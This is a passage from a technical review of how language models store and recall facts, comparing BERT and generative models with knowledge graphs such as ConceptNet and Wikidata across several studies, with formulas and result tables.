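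Their first experiment follows OLMo-3, an open generative model whose developers release copies from many stages of its training. Elhelo and colleagues took 105 copies of the version with 7 billion parameters and tested them on 230 facts about capitals, official languages, landmarks, company headquarters and musicians' instruments. They used six formats, with ten wordings of each:

- completing a sentence
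- filling a gap
- answering an open question
- picking the right answer from a list
- picking the wrong answer from a list
- judging whether a statement is true

Suppose the model can answer "What is the capital of France?" from the 40th copy on, and becomes able to handle multiple-choice questions at the 60th. If both formats draw on one store, it should pick Paris from a list by the 60th copy. In general, let $E(f,t)$ be the point at which the model first retrieves fact $f$ in format $t$, $E(f,\bar{t})$ the first point at which it retrieves $f$ in any other format, and $E(\cdot,t)$ the point at which it can handle format $t$ at all. A shared store predicts

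$$E(f,t) \le \max\big(E(f,\bar{t}),\, E(\cdot,t)\big)$$

The prediction failed in 47.9 percent of the 1,031 testable cases, and in 50.3 percent for a version with 32 billion parameters. The successes are not evidence for a shared store, because a model could also learn the same fact separately for each format.

The failure rate depends somewhat on the definitions. The larger model's rate fell to 33.5 percent when Elhelo and colleagues required a higher probability before counting a fact as retrieved, although this left fewer cases to test. They also counted a format as learned once the model could retrieve just a quarter of the facts in it, so some failures may come from formats that the model had only partly learned.

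A second analysis avoids this problem by examining each copy on its own. If formats differ only in how hard they are, the log probability of a right answer should be roughly the sum of a number $a_f$ for the fact and a number $b_t$ for the format:

$$\log p(f,t) \approx a_f + b_t$$

This pattern did not hold in any copy. In the final model, particular combinations of fact and format accounted for 23 percent of the variation in the scores. A single store could still produce some of this variation, for instance if the wrong options on a list are easy to rule out for certain facts.

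Once the model could produce an answer itself, as in an open question, the fact was available in another format on time in 40 to 90 percent of cases, compared with 3 to 42 percent when it could only recognise the answer or judge a statement. These figures exclude transfer to true-or-false judgments, where all the rates were higher. Recognising the right answer in a list probably takes less knowledge than producing it.

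### Switching off one format at a time

Elhelo and colleagues also looked for the parts of a network that serve one fact in one format. They used four generative models from the OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 families, with 7 to 27 billion parameters. For each combination of fact and format, they trained a mask, a list that marks every neuron and attention unit as selected or not. The training favoured small selections that met three conditions:

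- Switching the selected parts off should make the model fail on that fact in that format.
- If the question's subject is blanked out, restoring the selected parts' original activity should bring the answer back.
- Neither change should affect other facts, or the same fact in other formats.

They found such selections for every model and set of facts they tried. For official languages in the smallest OLMo-2 model, switching these selections off lowered accuracy on the target by 29 to 89 percent, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8 percent. These results come from wordings not used to train the masks.

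This is better evidence about storage than the knowledge neurons provide, because it shows that a model can lose a fact in one format and keep it in another. But the search was specifically for parts that serve a single format, so it can't rule out shared parts as well. Elhelo and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't know how many sets of parts encode the same fact.

Letting a model reason in writing before it answers made it less dependent on any one set of parts. In a test on landmarks with a Gemma-2 model, switching off the set for the format in use lowered accuracy by 20 to 72 percent when the model answered immediately, but by 12 to 30 percent when it reasoned first. Switching off the most damaging set from a different format lowered accuracy by at most 8 percent for immediate answers, but by 11 to 31 percent for answers with reasoning. Written reasoning apparently lets a model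 reach a fact by several routes.

### Encoded but not recalled

If access depends on the form of the question, a wrong answer doesn't prove that a fact is missing. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish facts that 13 generative models lack from facts they store but can't access. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia articles, such as the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

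They ask each question eight times, and the grade $g(q)$ is the share of gradable answers that are correct. A model *encodes* a fact $f$ if it usually succeeds on at least one of two tasks $\mathcal{E}_f$ that closely resemble its training. In one, it continues the original Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the answer. In the other, the last sentence of that passage becomes a question. A model *knows* the fact if it usually succeeds on all four of a set of questions $Q_f$ without the passage:

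$$\text{encodes } f: \ \exists q \in \mathcal{E}_f, \ g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{knows } f: \ \forall q \in Q_f, \ g(q) > 0.5$$

The four questions are two wordings of a direct question, such as where Oasis played its first gig, and two wordings of the reverse question, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but could not recall 25 to 33 percent of them without reasoning before they answered ("thinking"). With thinking, they still failed on 11 to 12 percent.

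Some of this gap comes from the definitions, since encoding requires one success and knowing requires four. A model that passed each question 93 percent of the time, independently of the others, would pass all four for about 75 percent of the facts ($0.93^4$). The passage might also help a model infer an answer it had not retained, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable answers.

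However, chance doesn't explain the pattern of failures. The table compares Gemini 3 Pro's results on facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages.

| Gemini 3 Pro (%) | Popular pages | Obscure pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5 | 94.5 |
| Encoded facts recalled without thinking | 84.6 | 63.3 |

Kandpal and colleagues' results suggested that models fail on rare facts because they never retained them. For the largest current models, the main difficulty now seems to be recalling such facts. However, even the obscure facts tested here come from Wikipedia, so the result may not extend to things that few texts mention. Model size still affects storage. The 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 failed to encode 85 percent of the facts, compared with 23 percent for the 27-billion-parameter version. BERT-large is smaller than any of these models, so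 missing facts probably explain more of its errors.

Reversed questions were also harder, an effect earlier researchers had named the reversal curse. GPT-5 recalled 83 percent of its encoded facts when the question was direct and 74 percent when it was reversed. But when Calderon and colleagues offered a list of possible answers, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and were easier for nine. The models could recognise the link in both directions, even when they could not produce the answer, whereas earlier researchers had often taken the reversal curse to mean that models learn a fact in one direction only. A masked model such as BERT learns to fill gaps anywhere in a sentence, so results about direction in generative models may not apply to it.

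Unlike direction, wording had no significant effect in any of 104 comparisons. Calderon and colleagues compared overall performance under two styles of wording, whereas ParaRel compares the answers fact by fact. Overall performance can be equal even if a model gets some facts right only in one style and others only in the other, so the result may not be the large improvement on BERT that it appears to be.

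Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it reduced the gap between popular and obscure facts from 21 points to 12.5, and for GPT-5, it reduced the gap between direct and reversed questions from 9 points to 2. In models designed for thinking, it recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had encoded but could not recall without it, and at most 20 percent of the facts they had not encoded. Since the questions don't require several steps of inference, Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model recall facts it has already encoded.

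BERT fills in a blank in a single pass and cannot write out intermediate steps. The closest substitute for this is to give it the same query in many wordings and combine the results, as Jiang and colleagues did.

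## Does flexibility explain why encoders outdo curated graphs?

*Cracking the Contextual Commonsense Code* (Da and Kasai, 2019) tested BERT and ConceptNet on the properties of everyday objects, and BERT did far better. A common explanation is that encoders are more flexible. Unlike BERT, though, a curated graph gives the same answer every time and lets an editor correct one fact without disturbing the rest.

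The idea goes back to the first comparisons. Petroni and colleagues point out that a language model needs no schema and that users can ask it about any relation they can put into words. Safavi and Koutra add that a schema limits how a graph stores and expresses knowledge and how users retrieve it. Schemas also take so much work to build and maintain that graphs are often very incomplete.

Neither paper tests whether flexibility causes the difference in scores, and the word covers several things that can vary separately:

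- coverage: an encoder gives some answer about any object, while a graph has entries for only some of them
- open relations: an encoder accepts relations that no schema lists, such as "worked with"
- graded similarity: vectors can place "sock" close to "shirt" and far from "zebra", while a link either exists or doesn't
- sensitivity to context: an encoder's vector for a word changes with the rest of the sentence
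- ease of use: a classifier can take a vector as it is, while someone has to turn a link into numbers first

Adding more entries of the same kind to a graph would close the gap if the cause is coverage, but would not help if the cause is the graph's fixed list of relations.

### A test on the properties of objects

Da and Kasai took their data from the CSLB property norms, in which people described everyday concepts. They dropped items with two-word names, ambiguous names or no GloVe vector, and report that 597 attributes remained, such as "is upright" and "is a toy". (That figure may really count concepts. Da and Kasai say they started from 638 attributes, but 638 is the number of concepts in the norms.)

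For BERT-large, they turned each pairing of an object and a property into a short sentence, such as "A shirt is made of cotton" or "A balloon deflates". BERT puts a special marker in front of its input, and they used the vector at that marker to represent the whole sentence. They then trained a separate classifier for each property. It multiplies the vector $\mathbf{x}$ by learned weights $\mathbf{w}$, adds a constant $b$, and converts the result into the probability that the object has the property:

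$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b)}}$$

To test "made of cotton", they trained the classifier on every object except one and had it classify the one left out. They repeated this for every object and calculated an F1 score from the predictions.

For ConceptNet, a program looked for a link between the object and the property, and picked one at random if it found several. Each type of link had its own randomly initialised vector, which the classifier received as input. A combined system concatenated this vector with BERT's.

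| Source of the vectors | Median F1 over properties (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| ConceptNet | 23.2 |
| GloVe | 46.1 |
| BERT-large | 82.7 |
| BERT-large and ConceptNet | 90.7 |

GloVe, a static embedding, has no schema and no sensitivity to context, yet it scored twice as high as ConceptNet. BERT scored 59.5 points higher than ConceptNet, and GloVe scored about 23 points higher. Sensitivity to context can therefore explain at most the remaining 37 points, which may also reflect differences in size and training text between BERT and GloVe.

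Da and Kasai also broke the results down by kind of property. "Perceptual" here means perceptible by a sense other than sight.

| Median F1 | GloVe | BERT-large | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class membership ("is a boat") | 89.1 | 100 | 10.9 |
| Visual ("is triangular") | 46.2 | 83.3 | 37.1 |
| Perceptual ("is chewy") | 49.0 | 80.0 | 31.0 |
| Functional ("does chop") | 44.4 | 78.3 | 33.9 |
| Encyclopedic ("does grow on trees") | 38.9 | 76.2 | 37.3 |

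GloVe already scored close to the maximum on class membership, so context could add little there. BERT's lead is about equally large on every other kind of property. This is a little surprising, because in other tests encoders captured some kinds of property much better than others. Part of the lead may therefore come from the set-up, which favoured BERT on every kind of property.

BERT's classifiers got some properties completely right, including "is a bird of prey", "has pollen" and "does live in rivers". They did worse on "has a strong smell", which people may rarely write down, but also on "is a toy", which should be common in text. They failed on "is creepy" and "is strong".

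### How much of the gap is missing entries?

Da and Kasai attribute ConceptNet's low score to coverage, and simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose a source is never wrong but contains only a share $c$ of the true pairs. Its precision is 1 and its recall is $c$, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot 1 \cdot c}{1 + c} = \frac{2c}{1 + c}$$

With $c = 0.13$, this gives $0.26 / 1.13$, or about 0.23, which is ConceptNet's score. An error-free graph would have to contain about 70 percent of the true pairs to match BERT's 82.7.

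The estimate of 13 percent recall hardly depends on the graph being perfect. If half of its positive answers were wrong, a recall of 15 percent would produce the same F1. ConceptNet is also too accurate to have got this score by finding nearly all the true pairs along with many false ones. In *(COMET-)ATOMIC 2020*, Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers check 3,000 of ConceptNet's commonsense triples, and the workers accepted 88.6 percent. Since the F1 of 23.2 is a median over properties, the recall estimate describes a typical property, not the graph as a whole.

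One would also expect low coverage from the graph's contents. Hwang and colleagues count 3.4 million English triples in ConceptNet, and 90 percent of them deal with categories or with words, such as synonyms. Only the other 10 percent cover facts such as what things are made of and what they can do.

The choice of test also affects the comparison. The CSLB norms come from volunteers with no connection to ConceptNet, so many of the properties they listed are missing from it. LAMA's commonsense queries come from ConceptNet, so the graph would answer all of them correctly, while BERT-large got only 19 percent right. Each source has many facts that the other lacks or fails to produce.

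The results of the combined system confirm this. Adding ConceptNet to BERT raised F1 from 82.7 to 90.7, almost halving the distance to a perfect score. That is more than ConceptNet's own score would suggest. If ConceptNet held a random 13 percent of the pairs that BERT misses, filling them in would raise F1 only to about 84 or 85, though this estimate is rough because medians don't combine exactly. A plausible reason for the larger gain is that some links are too weak to produce a "yes" from the classifier on their own but strong enough to decide cases that BERT's vector leaves uncertain. If so, ConceptNet's score of 23.2 understates how much useful information it contains.

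### What a fair test would equalise

ConceptNet was at a disadvantage partly because it lacks some entries, but also because its classifier received very little of what the graph does contain. For a shirt and cotton, the classifier got ten numbers that indicated a type of link. It got none of the shirt's other links, such as one to clothing, so it could not infer that a shirt resembles a sock. BERT's classifier got 1,024 numbers, and GloVe's got 300. Both could generalise from socks to shirts because the two words have similar vectors.

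The random starting values carry no information about the relations either. "MadeOf" and "PartOf" mean similar things, but their vectors were no more alike than those of "MadeOf" and "Antonym". ConceptNet may have lost more points when matching text to the graph's entries, since a property that people phrased one way can appear in the graph in different words.

The comparison between GloVe and BERT has a different problem. BERT's input sentence names both the object and the property, so the network can compute how well they fit together before passing its output to the classifier. A classifier that receives only the object's static vector has to learn the property from its training examples. Adding GloVe vectors for "made of cotton" would not help, because they would be the same for every object. In Forbes and colleagues' experiments, where the classifier received vectors for both the object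 and the property, GloVe was only 20 points behind BERT on F1, even though all of BERT's weights had been fine-tuned for the task. The two studies use different data, so comparing their results is only suggestive.

A fair test would use the same object-property pairs for each system, and vectors of about the same length. The graph's vectors would come from training on all its links. BERT would also be tested with only the object's name as input, to separate what it stores about the object from what it computes from the sentence. People would judge every pair to provide the labels, because the norms omit obvious properties.

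Most importantly, such a test would separately score the pairs that the graph covers and those it doesn't, which Da and Kasai combine into a single score. On covered pairs, a low score for the graph would show that its links are hard for a classifier to use. On uncovered pairs, the scores would show how well each system generalises.

### Graph links in a reading test

Da and Kasai also tested whether links help BERT with a more practical task, a reading test called MCScript 2.0. Each question comes with a story about an everyday activity and two possible answers, and the story often leaves the answer unstated. In one story the narrator makes fresh orange juice, and the question is whether someone plugged in the juicer after squeezing the oranges or after taking it out of its box.

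They fine-tuned BERT-large on such questions, with and without extra vectors for the links between words in the text. For example, if a story mentions "eat" and "dinner", ConceptNet supplies an "AtLocation" link. This time the training also adjusted the link vectors. They also used two other commonsense graphs, WebChild and ATOMIC.

| System | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.9 |
| BERT-large | 82.3 |
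| With ATOMIC | 82.5 |
| With WebChild | 82.7 |
| With ConceptNet | 83.1 |
| With all three graphs | 83.3 |
| With extra text | 84.5 |
| With extra text and all three graphs | 85.5 |
| People | 97.4 |

The extra text came from English exam passages that mention properties BERT had done badly on. It helped about twice as much as the graphs, though randomly chosen passages did almost as well, with an accuracy of 84.0. The graphs added one point with or without the extra text, so the links seem to supply something the passages don't. But Da and Kasai give only one accuracy for each system, and differences of a few tenths of a point could be due to chance.

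This test included no system that used a graph without BERT, so it can't show which of the two is better. Da and Kasai also matched 193 reading questions to 92 properties. They found no clear pattern between BERT's score on a property and its performance on the matching questions, except that BERT was less consistent on questions about the properties it had scored worst on.

### A graph with graded similarity

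Converting a graph's rigid links into word vectors makes it more flexible, and Speer and colleagues did this with ConceptNet before ELMo or BERT existed. They built a table with a row and a column for every term, filled each cell with the total strength of the links between the two terms, and compressed each row to 300 numbers. Two terms get similar vectors if they have links to the same things, even if no link connects them directly.

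They also combined the graph with static embeddings learned from text. The method, called retrofitting, starts from the text-based vectors $\hat{\mathbf{q}}_i$ and looks for new vectors $\mathbf{q}_i$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ \alpha_i \lVert \mathbf{q}_i - \hat{\mathbf{q}}_i \rVert^2 + \sum_{(i,j) \in E} \beta_{ij} \lVert \mathbf{q}_i - \mathbf{q}_j \rVert^2 \right]$$

The first term keeps each word near its original position. The second pulls it towards its neighbours in the graph, where $E$ is the set of links and $\beta_{ij}$ is larger for stronger links. If a word has no text-based vector, $\alpha_i$ is zero and its neighbours alone determine its position.

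Speer and colleagues named the result ConceptNet Numberbatch. It matched people's ratings of word relatedness more closely than any of the text-only embeddings they compared it with. On 374 analogy questions from the SAT, an American college admission test, Numberbatch got 56.1 percent right, compared with 48.6 percent for the best text-only embedding and 57.0 percent for the average college applicant. The margins of error for the two embeddings overlap slightly. On a test of choosing the sensible ending for a story, Numberbatch was no better than embeddings learned from text alone.

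Numberbatch gains graded similarity by discarding the relation labels. Its vectors record that nets and fish are related, but not that people use nets to catch fish. Da and Kasai didn't include Numberbatch or the vectors made from the graph alone. Either would have been a stronger baseline for BERT than a random vector for each type of link.

### More coverage under the same schema

A graph can gain coverage from a language model while keeping its schema, so coverage can be separated from flexibility. In *COMET*, Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) trained the generative model GPT on a graph's triples. The model receives a subject and a relation, such as "take a nap" and "Causes", and produces the object, "have energy". After training, it can complete triples about subjects the graph doesn't cover, but only for the relations it trained on.

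After COMET was trained on 100,000 ConceptNet triples covering 34 relations, people judged 91.7 percent of its completions correct. Of the triples it produced, 59 percent were not in the training data. Some of these were shortened versions of existing triples. For example, COMET wrote that a doctor can "save life", where the graph had "save person life". Others, such as the fact that driftwood is found on a beach, had nothing closely similar in the graph.

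Much of this knowledge came from ordinary text. Mangoes appeared in only one training triple, as something used for salsa, yet COMET produced (mango, IsA, fruit). A copy that had never trained on text produced (mango, IsA, spice). That copy still got 83.5 percent of its completions right, partly because it repeated known triples more often, with only 36 percent of its triples being new.

COMET also did well on ATOMIC, whose relations describe the causes and effects of everyday events, such as what a person needs to do before going to the store. People accepted 77.5 percent of COMET's completions, compared with 86.2 percent of ATOMIC's own entries.

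Hwang and colleagues extended this work with a larger graph, ATOMIC 2020, which has 1.33 million triples and 23 relations. One new relation covers what objects are for, including unusual uses such as wearing a popcorn bucket as a hat. Another, "HinderedBy", covers obstacles, such as an allergy that stops someone from adopting a cat. They made the test harder by using only subjects that never appear as subjects in the training triples. BART, one of the models they trained, pairs a BERT-like encoder with a generator.

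| Triples that people accepted (%) | ATOMIC 2020 | ConceptNet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, not trained on the graph | 36.6 | 50.3 |
| GPT-3, given a few examples | 73.0 | – |
| GPT-2 XL, trained on the graph | 72.5 | 74.5 |
| BART, trained on the graph | 84.5 | 75.5 |
| The graph's own entries | 91.3 | 88.6 |

Training on a fixed schema with a limited list of relations improved these models' results. It doubled GPT-2 XL's score on ATOMIC 2020, and BART, trained the same way, beat GPT-3 with less than a four-hundredth of its parameters. For the "HinderedBy" relation, people accepted 85 percent of BART's answers and 1.3 percent of those from GPT-2 XL without this training.

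GPT-2 XL may have had much of the necessary knowledge without being able to identify what sort of answer the researchers wanted. GPT-3's score after a few examples supports this explanation, although its far larger size may also have helped. Because the test subjects were new, Hwang and colleagues suggest that training on a graph teaches a model an "interface" to what it learned from text, more than new facts. If so, the list of relations helps to draw out knowledge the model already has. These results date from 2020, and later models may need less help.

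Hwang and colleagues also argue that no hand-built graph will ever cover enough commonsense knowledge. The small overlap between existing graphs supports this. Only 0.1 percent of the original ATOMIC's triples also appear in ConceptNet's commonsense part, mostly because the two cover different subjects. Automatic extraction doesn't solve the problem. TransOMCS, a graph that a program extracted from web text, has 18 million triples, but people accepted only 42 percent of a sample, and it contains less than 8 percent of ConceptNet's commonsense triples. When BART trained on it, people accepted 24 percent of the model's answers, so the graph's size did not make up for the lack of human checking.

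### Relations that no schema lists

COMET shows that a model can widen a graph's coverage while using only the graph's existing relations. But graphs lack some relations altogether. Razniewski, Yates and colleagues (2021) note in *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases* that none of the major graphs has a relation for who worked with whom, or for which person a song is about. When they prompted GPT-3 with "Turing worked with" and similar phrases, it named John Womersley, Hugh Alexander and Gordon Welchman, who were all colleagues of Alan Turing. Handling such relations is the clearest advantage of an open set of relations, but the evidence is a handful of examples.

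A user still has to tell the model which relation is meant. Bouraoui, Camacho-Collados and Schockaert (2019), in *Inducing Relational Knowledge from BERT*, do this with examples instead of a name. Given pairs such as Paris and France or Tokyo and Japan, their method works out the relation in three steps:

1. It collects Wikipedia sentences that mention both words of a pair, and treats each as a pattern with two gaps.
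2. It tests each pattern on the other pairs and keeps those for which BERT often fills the gaps correctly. "Paris is the capital of France" passes because the pattern also suits Tokyo and Japan. "The Eiffel tower is in Paris, France" does not.
3. It inserts pairs into the remaining patterns and fine-tunes BERT to judge whether the resulting sentence is true. Wrong pairs for training come from swapping the two words or mixing words from different pairs.

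The method can test a new pair even if no sentence in Wikipedia mentions both words. The last step is necessary because BERT fills gaps in nonsensical sentences as readily as in sensible ones. When Bouraoui and colleagues replaced the city in a capital-of pattern with "Macintosh", BERT's top predictions included "Apple". The two words are related, but a schema that requires a city and a country would have rejected the query.

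Small changes in wording also have large effects. BERT-large completed "Recessions are caused by ____" with "inflation", but when Bouraoui and colleagues added "often" before "caused", it answered "stress". So although BERT can be queried about an open set of relations, its answers can change with the wording, an inconsistency that other researchers have measured.

Feldman, Davison and Rush (2019), in *Commonsense Knowledge Mining from Pretrained Models*, kept ConceptNet's relations but did no training on its triples. They wrote several sentence patterns for each relation and had GPT-2 pick the most natural version, such as "a musician can play a musical instrument". BERT-large then scored the triple by how much the subject $h$ raises the probability of the object $t$ under relation $r$:

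$$\text{PMI}(t, h \mid r) = \log p(t \mid h, r) - \log p(t \mid r)$$

The subtraction removes the advantage of objects that are likely whatever the subject is. (The full method gives the first term an adjustable weight and averages the score with one for the reverse direction.)

This method reached an F1 of 78.8 on 2,400 triples, half from ConceptNet and half with a randomly replaced part. The best model trained on 100,000 ConceptNet triples reached 89.2. But BERT did better on triples that a program had extracted from Wikipedia. People rated each method's 100 highest-scoring triples from 0 to 4, and BERT's averaged 3.00, against 2.61 for the best of the trained models.

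That reversal is some, though not strong, evidence that a model trained on a graph inherits the graph's limits. Feldman and colleagues used the ratings to choose the weight in their formula, and a version with different sentence patterns scored only 2.56. Translating relations into words also introduces errors. They found that 12 of 100 sentences misrepresented the triple, as when (golf, HasProperty, good) became "golf is a good", and such triples had an average rating of 1.18.

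Sun, Yu and colleagues (2020) ran the most direct test of whether relations need names, in *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension with Contextualized Commonsense Knowledge*. They used a Chinese version of RoBERTa and a reading test for learners of Chinese in which most questions require knowledge that the text doesn't state. Their extra training material came from film and television scripts. A program paired a character's line with a stage direction, such as a hesitant line with "thinking", and kept the whole scene as context. Nobody labelled the relation between the line and the direction. For comparison, they trained the encoder on about as many triples from the Chinese part of ConceptNet.

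| Extra training material | Accuracy on the reading test (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4 |
| Script pairs with their scene | 75.2 |
| Script pairs alone | 74.2 |
| ConceptNet pairs with the relation's name | 74.1 |
| ConceptNet pairs alone | 72.7 |

Unnamed relations in context helped about a point more than named ones. But removing the relation names from ConceptNet lowered the encoder's score by 1.4 points, leaving it worse off than with no extra material, so the names are useful. The encoder needs some indication of how two phrases are related, which either a label or a scene can provide. The scripts' whole scenes also give an encoder much more text to learn from than a subject, a label and an object do, and their dialogue may be closer to the material in a language exam.

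These experiments give much stronger evidence that BERT outperforms ConceptNet because of coverage than because of open relations. Graded similarity probably contributes too, because it lets a classifier extend what it learns about socks to shirts. The effect of context is uncertain because BERT receives the whole sentence and its competitors don't.

### The price of flexibility

A drawback of wide coverage is that a model also answers questions that have no correct answer. Razniewski and colleagues illustrate this with Turing, who never married. Wikidata explicitly lists his spouse as "no value", which is more informative than a missing link, because a missing link could also mean that nobody has recorded a marriage. GPT-3 completed "Alan Turing married" with "Sara Lavington". Asked to complete "the first woman on the moon was", it named Sally Ride and other astronauts, although no woman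 had landed there.

Knowledge graphs and language models also fail differently when an answer exists. The computer scientist Yann LeCun is a citizen of France and the United States. Wikidata listed only France, which was correct but incomplete. GPT-3 gave France a probability of 67 percent, but it gave Canada 26 percent and the United States a very low probability.

Whether a user should prefer gaps or errors depends on what an error costs. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, no answer is worth 0 and a wrong answer costs $k$. A graph that covers a share $c$ of the queries and is never wrong is worth $c$ per query. A model that always answers, and is right for a share $a$ of the queries, is worth $a - k(1 - a)$. The model is the better choice if

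$$k < \frac{a - c}{1 - a}$$

If a graph covers 13 percent of queries and a model is right 60 percent of the time, the model does better unless an error does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as a right answer does good. If the graph covers half of the queries, that limit drops to 0.25. A model's flexibility is therefore most valuable where graphs are sparse, as they are for commonsense knowledge.

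A model could avoid some of this loss by answering only when it is likely to be right. Under the same assumptions, an answer is worth giving if its probability of being right exceeds $k/(1+k)$. That requires trustworthy probabilities, but the confidence scores of BERT and similar encoders are far too high. Current generative models can decline to answer, but Wang and Song found that they don't always do so for invented names.

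Language models are also weak at producing lists. At the time of Razniewski and colleagues' paper, Wikidata had all 73 Turing Award winners, and a single query could return them. GPT-3 mixed real winners with other computer scientists, and a ranked list of predictions doesn't show where the right answers end. A schema also supports queries that combine several relations, and Safavi and Koutra count accurate, consistent and interpretable answers to such queries among its main strengths.

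Mistakes are much easier to correct in a graph. GPT-3 completed "Alan Turing died in the town of" with "Warrington", but he died in Wilmslow. Razniewski and colleagues suspect that the error comes from reports about a memorial plaque on Warrington Crescent in London, near his birthplace. They can't confirm this, because the model keeps no record of where an answer came from. A Wikidata editor who found the same mistake could check the source attached to the entry and change one value. The nearest equivalent in BERT, editing individual neurons, usually failed in Dai and colleagues' experiments.

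## What happens when encoders and graphs are combined?

Da and Kasai's system, which combines BERT with ConceptNet, scored eight points higher than BERT alone. This suggests that BERT lacks some of what ConceptNet holds, since adding a graph to an encoder that already held everything in it would change nothing. The gain doesn't prove that facts were missing, however, because an added graph usually brings extra parameters and extra training, and either can raise a score on its own. A combined system can also fail to improve just because the two sources fit together badly.

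Dieudonat, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Combination of Contextual Word Embeddings and Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, tried the simplest combination with ELMo and Freebase, a collaborative knowledge graph. They joined ELMo's vector for a name to a vector trained on the graph, and had a simple classifier predict what type of thing the name refers to. The graph's vector did better than ELMo's, and the two together did about as well as the graph's alone. However, the test favoured the graph, because the correct types also came from Freebase.

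### How KnowBERT looks up a name

Later systems put the added information inside the encoder. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2019), in *Knowledge Enhanced Contextual Word Representations*, built KnowBERT by inserting a lookup step near the top of BERT-base, after the tenth of its 12 layers. For a sentence such as "Prince recorded Purple Rain", the lookup works like this:

1. A fixed dictionary finds stretches of text that might name something. For each one it lists up to 30 candidate entities, with a prior probability $p$ for each. "Prince" might mean the musician or a royal title.
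2. The network combines BERT's vectors for the words in each stretch $m$ into a single vector $\mathbf{s}_m$. These vectors then exchange information, so "Purple Rain" can influence the reading of "Prince".
3. A small network gives each candidate $k$ a score $\psi_{mk}$, based on its prior probability and on how well its stored vector $\mathbf{e}_{mk}$ matches $\mathbf{s}_m$.
4. The lookup drops candidates with low scores, turns the remaining scores into weights, and adds the weighted average of the candidates' vectors to $\mathbf{s}_m$:

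$$\mathbf{s}'_m = \mathbf{s}_m + \sum_k \frac{\exp(\psi_{mk})}{\sum_j \exp(\psi_{mj})} \, \mathbf{e}_{mk}$$

5. Every word in the sentence updates its own vector by attention, taking most from the enriched vectors $\mathbf{s}'_m$ that match it best. BERT's remaining layers then run as usual.

If the musician scored 2 and the title scored 0, the musician's vector would get 88 percent of the weight. KnowBERT can therefore use both readings, whereas querying a knowledge graph requires choosing one.

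Peters and colleagues first trained the lookup on text in which people had marked what each name refers to. They then trained the whole network, apart from the stored vectors, on BERT's original tasks and the lookup task together. Whenever they hid a word during training, they also hid its candidates, because these would have revealed the word.

One version of KnowBERT has vectors for about 470,000 Wikipedia entities. Another uses WordNet, a hand-built dictionary that links word senses by relations such as "is a kind of". A third uses both. To test recall, Peters and colleagues turned 90,000 Wikidata facts into sentences such as "Adidas was founded by Adolf Dassler" and hid either the subject or the object.

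| Model | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.09 |
| BERT-large | 0.11 |
| KnowBERT with WordNet | 0.22 |
| KnowBERT with Wikipedia | 0.26 |
| KnowBERT with both | 0.31 |

A large part of KnowBERT's gain must come from something other than curated links. WordNet is mainly a dictionary and contains little about who founded which company, yet adding it more than doubled BERT-base's score. The Wikipedia vectors come from the text of each entity's page and contain no triples. Peters and colleagues mention that vectors derived from Wikidata's relations did not improve results in early experiments.

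### Giving BERT a vector for each entity

Poerner and colleagues' E-BERT is a much cheaper way to add entity vectors. It leaves BERT completely unchanged. The vectors come from Wikipedia2Vec, a static embedding that places words and Wikipedia entities in one space, using the text and the links between pages. BERT can't use them directly, because its own input vectors are arranged differently. Poerner and colleagues therefore looked for a matrix $\mathbf{W}$ that converts one arrangement into the other. They fitted it on the words $x$ that both vocabularies contain, by minimising

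$$\sum_x \lVert \mathbf{W} \mathbf{v}_x - \mathbf{b}_x \rVert^2$$

where $\mathbf{v}_x$ is the word's Wikipedia2Vec vector and $\mathbf{b}_x$ is its input vector in BERT. The same matrix then converts the entity vectors, although BERT has never encountered any of them. In the best version, the input contains the converted vector followed by the ordinary name, so BERT receives both the identity of Jean Marais and the spelling "Jean Marais". Training Wikipedia2Vec took about six hours on ordinary processors, whereas KnowBERT's training needed up to four graphics cards.

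The table shows results on the Google-RE and T-REx parts of LAMA and on LAMA-UHN, the version without names that reveal the answer. ERNIE is another system from 2019 that adds entity vectors to BERT-base and trains it further.

| Precision at one (%) | LAMA | LAMA-UHN |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 29.2 | 20.2 |
| ERNIE | 30.4 | 24.7 |
| KnowBERT with both sources | 31.7 | 24.6 |
| E-BERT, base size | 36.2 | 31.1 |
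| BERT-large | 30.6 | 23.0 |
| E-BERT, large size | 34.2 | 29.5 |

KnowBERT's advantage over BERT-base is far smaller in Poerner and colleagues' test than in its creators' own. It disappeared when Poerner and colleagues kept only the queries whose subject KnowBERT has a vector for, with both models scoring 32.0. On the LAMA-UHN queries among these, KnowBERT still led by 2.3 points.

E-BERT improves most where a name suggests the wrong answer. BERT-base gave the wrong native language for four of the five French-speaking actors. E-BERT corrected three of these errors, and KnowBERT corrected one.

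ERNIE is the only system in the table with vectors trained on Wikidata's triples. It uses TransE, a method that arranges vectors so that the subject's vector plus the relation's vector lands near the object's:

$$\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{r} \approx \mathbf{o}$$

E-BERT beat ERNIE, which uses curated links between people, places and organisations, by about six points on both tests. E-BERT's vectors were learned from Wikipedia, which was also most of BERT's training text. This suggests that a lack of curated links wasn't BERT's main problem, and that many of the facts were available to BERT in training but it failed to retain them or couldn't retrieve them from a name alone. A separate vector for each entity gives those facts a fixed place, as a graph does, without requiring anyone to curate triples.

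### Do the gains on other tasks come from facts?

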